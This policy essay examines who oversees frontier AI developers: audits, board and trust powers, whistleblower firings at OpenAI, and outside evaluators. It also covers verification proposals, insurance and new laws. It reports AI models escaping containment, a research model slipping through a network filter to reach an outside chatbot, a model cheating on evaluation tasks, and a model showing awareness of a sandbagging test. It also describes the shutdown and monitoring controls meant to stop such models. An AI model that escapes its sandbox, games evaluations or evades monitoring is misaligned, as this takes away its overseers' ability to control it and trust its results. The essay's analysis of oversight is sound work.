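| Governance | Who can approve, escalate or override a decision | Slowly | Low |

Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and can delay a release. They also leave gaps, because a model with a filter that blocks every harmful answer can still have its weights stolen.

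The other two levels are more relevant to what went wrong at OpenAI. An audit of its monitoring could have found the gap in coverage of research runs. A governance audit could have checked whether on-call staff knew when to stop a test and whom to tell.

Gomez and colleagues expect governance audits to stay valid longest because decision-making structures rarely change. That may be true of a bank, but OpenAI changed its rules for training and escalation several times in the second half of 2026. Annual audits would also be too infrequent for models, because a developer may release about three between audits. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest different schedules for different risks, from yearly reviews to continuous checks.

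A developer also has to choose between in-house auditors, who pose less of a security risk, and an outside firm, which may be more independent. Gomez and colleagues favour a compromise in which an internal chief brings in outside specialists. Only some of the auditors would see the most sensitive material, and the company could limit how long they had access or make them work in a secure room.

European rules encourage this kind of check but don't require internal audit. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to make someone responsible for checking that their risk controls are adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Each company can decide who does the checking.

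### Does reporting to the board make auditors more candid?

Research on ordinary companies suggests that good internal audit helps, but gives less support to the idea that the reporting line matters most. *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management* (Prawitt, Smith and Wood, 2009) found fewer signs of earnings management at companies with better internal audit. Its measure of quality combined several features, including the auditors' competence and objectivity, so the study cannot isolate the effect of reporting to the board.

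*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment in which experienced internal auditors felt more personally threatened when reporting a high risk of fraud to the board's audit committee than to management. They also gave lower estimates of the risk when reporting to the committee. A likely reason is that a bad report to the board embarrasses managers the auditor still has to work with. If those managers also influence the auditor's pay, a direct line to the board could lower the reporting rate.

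Career plans can have a similar effect. Some companies use internal audit as a training post for future managers, and *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015) linked this practice to weaker financial reporting. At an AI developer, an auditor who expects to join a model-building team next year has a reason not to antagonise that team now. Developers may still be tempted to copy the practice because so few people have the necessary expertise. The board probably needs to control auditors' pay and dismissal as well as receive their reports.

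### Who can say no at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, executives can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions.

In October 2025, as part of a restructuring, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. The committee can only halt releases it knows about. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI but not on the board of the company.

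Anthropic's main outside check is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors, so their interests are more separate from the company's than those of executives or ordinary investors. But the trust works mainly through the directors it elects and does not review each release. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust may also not use a power it has. For example, it did not request an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

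Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose board also oversees search, advertising and other businesses. DeepMind has internal safety councils, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it is unclear which internal body can halt a release without executives' agreement. The index criticises OpenAI on similar grounds and recommends removing its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

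On paper, OpenAI's committee has the clearest power over a particular release, and Anthropic's trustees have the most independence from the company's finances. These formal arrangements don't show how often either body has disagreed with management.

### Staff who report problems

Employees may know about a problem long before the board does. Under California's 2025 law on frontier AI, large developers must give staff who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report them internally, and must pass these reports on to directors at least once a quarter. The law also protects those staff from retaliation if they report to the authorities.

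A dispute at OpenAI shows the limits of such protection. Around the end of September 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that they feared the company's handling of the firings had discouraged others from speaking freely.

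Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. He had been the technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. The researchers' letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it outside the company. OpenAI has not explained in detail what they did wrong, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was retaliation or a justified response to a leak.

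The law may not help employees who report problems. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who says that California protects whistleblowers who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Bullock thinks that is probably right, and there is a case for it, since companies have real secrets to protect. But it leaves employees with few options if managers do not act on an internal report and no government agency has the expertise or authority to deal with the problem. Managers at OpenAI reportedly did not act on an internal report before the July attack.

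The firings may also affect outside reviews. Staff who help an evaluator need to know what they are allowed to say. If the rules are vague and staff can be fired for breaking them, they are safest giving short answers to difficult questions.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies. It gave them public documents and companies' answers to a survey, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

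On governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+, Alibaba Cloud a D−, and the other four companies an F. Three of the four indicators in this area concern whistleblowing, and only one covers the company's structure and mandate, so the grades reflect how companies treat staff who speak up more than the powers of their boards. The reviewers also look beyond written policies. The index calls Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but says the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred criticism.

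The index is useful for finding gaps, such as the missing authority at Google DeepMind, but its grades are rough. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, so a low grade may partly reflect secrecy. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. It also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's pauses and the firings, so a new edition could look quite different.

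### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in 2026. On August 18 it announced that it had taken a two-week pause from reinforcement learning aimed at preparing models for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as reasons the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework.

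At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity remained paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. The threshold therefore seems to have had some effect before release. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

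The next pause followed another escape on September 20, when an internal research model found a gap in the filter on its network connection and used it to consult an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

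OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on October 1 after adding safeguards and barring internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI did not resume training the model that had escaped and planned a new run to replace it.

These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop valuable work without a regulator's order. But both came after agents had escaped, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats asked the company to stay paused until independent oversight existed. Frontier training had been running again for a month when that report came out on October 31.

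### A faster way to stop

OpenAI has since made its internal checks more formal. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about how risky a system is. The paper described full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal.

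OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a review between stages. This should catch some problems earlier than a single review before release would. During research, OpenAI keeps models off the live internet and has its strongest models continually look for ways out of the test environment. This is a sensible job for them because a successful escape is easy to verify, though they may share blind spots with the models they are helping to contain.

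A central system can also halt work across OpenAI's research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also does so if the system itself breaks down. This directly addresses the failed shutdown in September. If the person who acknowledged that alert had immediately decided to stop the run, a working system like this would have ended it less than 20 minutes after the escape, instead of nearly three hours after.

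The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop, so a faster switch would not have helped on June 27. Safety cases and staged reviews have the same problem if the person who judges them is also responsible for releasing the model on time.

### Rules that a company can rewrite

A company that writes its own safety rules can also change them. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In August 2026, as Astra approached the highest threshold, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. The reason was fair, since most of the text dated from 2023 and models had changed a great deal. But a developer also has the most to gain from moving a limit when its model reaches it.

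The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. It singles out version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and recommends that Anthropic reverse the change.

The argument for loosening such promises is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a wider slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. According to the index, however, these offers depend on companies in several countries stopping at the same time under terms they can verify. Nobody has defined what would trigger such a pause or who would judge it, so the offers don't yet commit any company to stopping.

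Even rules that don't change need someone to interpret them. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as its first to have "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place. If so, the release may have broken a California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

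OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. That reading may be sincere, but the rule was ambiguous and a launch depended on its meaning. This is the kind of case in which Moore and colleagues found that people's judgment shifts towards the side they have a stake in. A board committee or internal auditor could at least have settled the meaning before the release.

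OpenAI later published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), on how it meets its legal duties. The framework's risk process applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. The company reviews the document at least once a year, and Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the people who can propose changes include OpenAI's own head of safety systems, chief information security officer and general counsel.

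OpenAI itself accepts that this is a weakness. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs writes that leading developers "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks" and calls for mandatory national standards and independent verification (Lehane, 2026). Until such standards exist, a law that holds a company to its own framework can encourage it to promise less, because a company that promises less is less likely to break the law.

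## Does hiring outside evaluators solve the problem?

If the law required independent verification, as OpenAI now proposes, someone would still have to choose the verifier, pay for the work and arrange access to the models. Today the developer usually does most of this. It often also agrees the scope of the work and approves what the evaluator publishes, so an outside evaluator can still depend on the developer it is checking.

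### Outside, but still dependent

The table compares four arrangements on these points. The terms for contracted evaluators come from OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which includes extracts from the company's contracts.

| Arrangement | Selection | Payment | Access | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic invites METR | No fee | Full report, some internal documents, written answers | The argument in the report | Anthropic could redact, and in 2026 could veto |
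| Outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI invites the investigators | No fee, but about $400,000 of free model use | Six days on site, over a thousand transcripts | Seven agreed questions | OpenAI could remove most non-public information |
| Evaluators under contract to OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI offers money or credits, which some decline | Early versions of a model, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Open-ended tests of a particular ability | OpenAI must approve |
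| UK and US government institutes | Government | Taxpayers | Whatever the developer agrees to give | The institute can choose which risks to study | Limited, though the UK publishes more than most |

METR tries to avoid depending on developers' money. According to TIME, its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop tests for AI. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. But it accepts free credits for using their models. METR doesn't profit from these credits as it would from a fee, but a developer can limit how much an evaluator examines by offering fewer of them.

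Commercial evaluators have to earn fees. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the result, which rules out the crudest kind of pressure. However, Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator may still believe a favourable report will bring in more work.

Evaluators also need OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the contract extracts do not limit its approval to those grounds. The extracts also make the contract's terms confidential, so an evaluator could not freely tell readers how much control it had given OpenAI.

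Government institutes are formally the most independent evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. But it too depends on developers for access to unreleased models, and access seems to be getting worse for outside testers generally. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some now get days with a model instead of weeks, and that testers often share a single connection with a usage limit. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that because companies give this access voluntarily, evaluators have to "stay on their good side".

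### The developers' case and the limits of the field

Developers describe outside testing as a complement to their own work. OpenAI argues that outside testing brings in different methods and expertise and guards against the company confirming what it already believes. Outsiders can also review experiments that they could not run themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could retrain it to be dangerous in biology or hacking. Few outsiders had the computers or skills to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the experiment in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions.

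This is a sensible division of labour, although a reviewer can more easily find a flaw in a company's experiment than notice that an experiment is missing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also calls outside assessments a complement to internal ones and leaves their timing and depth to developers. This lets a developer avoid the review it would find most inconvenient.

Even a developer that wanted the strictest possible review might struggle to get one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. In January 2026, METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Difficult tests are also expensive to build. The head of EquiStamp, a commercial evaluator, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000,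 so the flaws alone for a 20-flaw test would cost $1 million to $2 million.

The field is also small, so evaluators and developers have close ties. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. Critics also object to some evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Evaluators with friends at a company might be too lenient, while those who already believe AI is dangerous might be too harsh. Companies reply that former employees are well suited to testing models, which is true but makes it more important to disclose such ties.

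Secrecy is harder to resolve. Evaluators need information that could help a competitor or an attacker, so some confidentiality is justified. But readers cannot easily tell whether a developer withheld a detail because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing.

The methods themselves are still immature. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives several examples of results that could have misled readers:

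- METR's first calculation suggested that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After METR excluded runs in which the model had cheated, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.
- The UK institute increased the amount of text a model could process during a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit.
- Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but its reasoning showed signs that it recognised the test in 52% of cases.

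The last two examples show why access matters. An evaluator with a tight usage limit could greatly underestimate a model, and without access to the model's reasoning, Apollo would have seen only the reassuring scores. The AI Security Institute has written that the science is too immature for an outside evaluation to certify a model as safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) still calls it notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

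OpenAI now asks outsiders who test its models' abilities to include at least one run in Codex, its coding product. The request makes sense because many people use the models that way, but it also lets the company influence how outsiders test its models.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed replacing these varied arrangements with frontier AI audits. An auditor would verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its practices against agreed standards, using non-public information. The audit would cover the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company's overall risk. An accurate audit of OpenAI's public products, for instance, could have entirely missed the danger from the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

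The proposal has four levels, which indicate how confident an auditor can be.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system and some internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that are hard to bring out, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
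| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to models' internals, samples of training records, staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, records and relevant staff | The company has no large undisclosed training runs, and its main safety claims hold | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties |
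| 4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | The claims hold even if the company tries hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A higher assurance level means that the auditor's conclusion depends less on trusting the company. It does not mean that the company is safer, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are poor.

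The proposal recommends at least level 1 for all frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Level 2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those within three months of the best. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic was among the first at level 1. In January, Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026. With early investment, they thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. They estimated that a level 2 audit would cost about $1 million or more, and that levels 3 and 4 would cost several million dollars a year.

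The first two levels are much better at finding mistakes than lies. That may be enough for problems nobody is trying to hide, as the gap in OpenAI's monitoring seems to have been. But neither would protect much against a developer determined to conceal a dangerous model.

The proposal also includes safeguards for auditors' independence. Lead auditors could not own shares directly in the company they audit, and other members of the team would have to declare theirs. Auditors would keep consulting separate from auditing and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a developer. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. A separate body would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation.

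Audit firms would also avoid earning too much from any one client. Other professions often cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. A firm would need at least seven clients to meet a 15% cap and at least ten to meet a 10% cap. There are so few frontier developers that most firms could meet such a cap only by also doing other work.

Payment is the least settled part. A developer could pay its own auditor at the recommended minimum level, but at level 3 the money must come from someone else. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, but did not choose one because there was little evidence about them. Some of the paper's many contributors also have a stake in the outcome, including staff of METR and Apollo Research, which could carry out audits, and of the AI Underwriting Company, which could use them. Fortune (2026) lists that company among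 the funders of AVERI, the nonprofit institute that Brundage founded.

### Changing who chooses and who pays

The most prominent proposal in US politics relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs). *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the nonprofit Fathom, describes a model in which government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licensed private organisations compete to check whether developers achieve them. Fathom has drafted model legislation for the idea. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs.

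AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law and AI republished, objects that developers would typically still choose and pay the organisations that certify them. These organisations would compete for developers' business, and a strict one could lose clients to a lenient one.

The best reply is that an IVO could also lose its licence. Auditors in Gujarat could lose their certificates too, but their reports were unreliable until a reform changed how they were chosen, paid and checked. The threat is credible only if someone regularly repeats the verifiers' tests. Government would need experts for that, although far fewer than if it did all the testing, because it could re-check a random sample. Supporters of IVOs also argue that private experts can keep technical standards more up to date than a government agency can.

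A regulator could instead assign a licensed verifier to each developer and pay for the work from a levy on the industry. Developers would then no longer choose their verifiers or pay them directly, and the results from Gujarat and from Italian local government suggest that this could make verifiers more candid. Experts are scarce, and a specialist in biological weapons cannot replace one in hacking, so the regulator could assign verifiers at random within each speciality. It would also need the power to set minimum access, because a developer could otherwise give an unwelcome verifier only two days and a slow connection.

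The essay in AI Frontiers argues for mandatory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a developer's risk loses its own money. If an insurer covers $1 billion of damage and puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1% when it is really 1%, it will undercharge by about $9 million a year, which gives it a good reason to pay for a careful evaluation. The Institute for Law and AI points out that an insurer covering most of a neighbourhood gains more from fire safety than any single homeowner does. An insurer that covered several AI developers might likewise pay for safety research that none of them would fund alone.

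But insurers learn slowly from rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a 90% chance that none will happen in ten years, and in that time an insurer that underestimates the risk can win clients with low prices. An insurer also bears losses only up to the policy's limit. If a disaster causes $50 billion of damage, an insurer that covers $1 billion pays only 2% of it.

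Insurers may not want the business either. Tech Policy Press, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers cannot see whether clients have the AI controls they claim. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such controls. Insurance could change whom an evaluator works for, but insurers would still need evaluators with good access.

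In September 2026, AI executives were discussing how to test advanced models, and the White House favoured letting the industry police itself, according to Curi. A White House official told Curi that the leading AI companies "haven't agreed on anything". An industry standards body could agree on common tests and collect fees from all its members, so that no evaluator relied on a single company, but the companies would control it together. The nuclear industry's body was backed by a regulator that could shut down a plant. The chemical industry's code had no real penalties in its first decade and did little to reduce pollution. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models, which some people thought unlikely because the companies compete fiercely.

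When governments test AI systems directly, the developer no longer chooses or pays the evaluator, and legal powers could also guarantee the testers access. However, Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments cannot pay enough to attract and keep the experts they need, and that governments should not hold all the power over AI oversight. They favour private audits under public supervision. Government testers may also face political pressure to help their own country's companies.

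On present evidence, assigning licensed verifiers and re-checking some of their work looks the most promising of these options, because it directly addresses the conflict of interest and needs fewer government experts than direct testing. But even a well-chosen verifier can start work too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests, before anyone considers releasing it. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight also begins too late without records made at the time. Verifiers need such records to judge decisions like the one on June 27 to let OpenAI's test continue.

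### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, laws more often require developers to publish safety information than to let outsiders check it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects whistleblowers and requires developers to publish frameworks explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, according to The Hill. New York also requires developers to publish a safety framework, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. In that article, one of Fathom's founders complains that such laws leave developers "grading their own homework". In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI send their safety frameworks to the European Commission and publish summaries where necessary.

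The EU comes closest to a duty to accept outside testing. Brundage and colleagues explain that companies that sign the code agree to independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. As of January, Meta and Chinese developers had not signed.

No US federal statute requires outside testing of frontier models. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to leading models before release, but refusing may be risky in practice. Lawfare reported in October that the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models, and described the system as licensing in all but name.

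Illinois has gone furthest on audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits and sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

California has so far regulated AI auditors instead of requiring audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the governor signed two bills on September 9. SB 813 sets criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and the California State Senate describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. OpenAI supported both bills, while a software trade association objected that separate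 state rules could conflict with national and international standards still in development.

Virginia is studying how to license IVOs. Connecticut has created a pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a developer in court but not fully protect it from liability. The federal FRONTIER Act has not become law. It would require independent audits and set uniform national standards, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

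Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models without an invitation from their developers, to restrict the models' sale and to fine the developers. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission has little power over testing, the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened.
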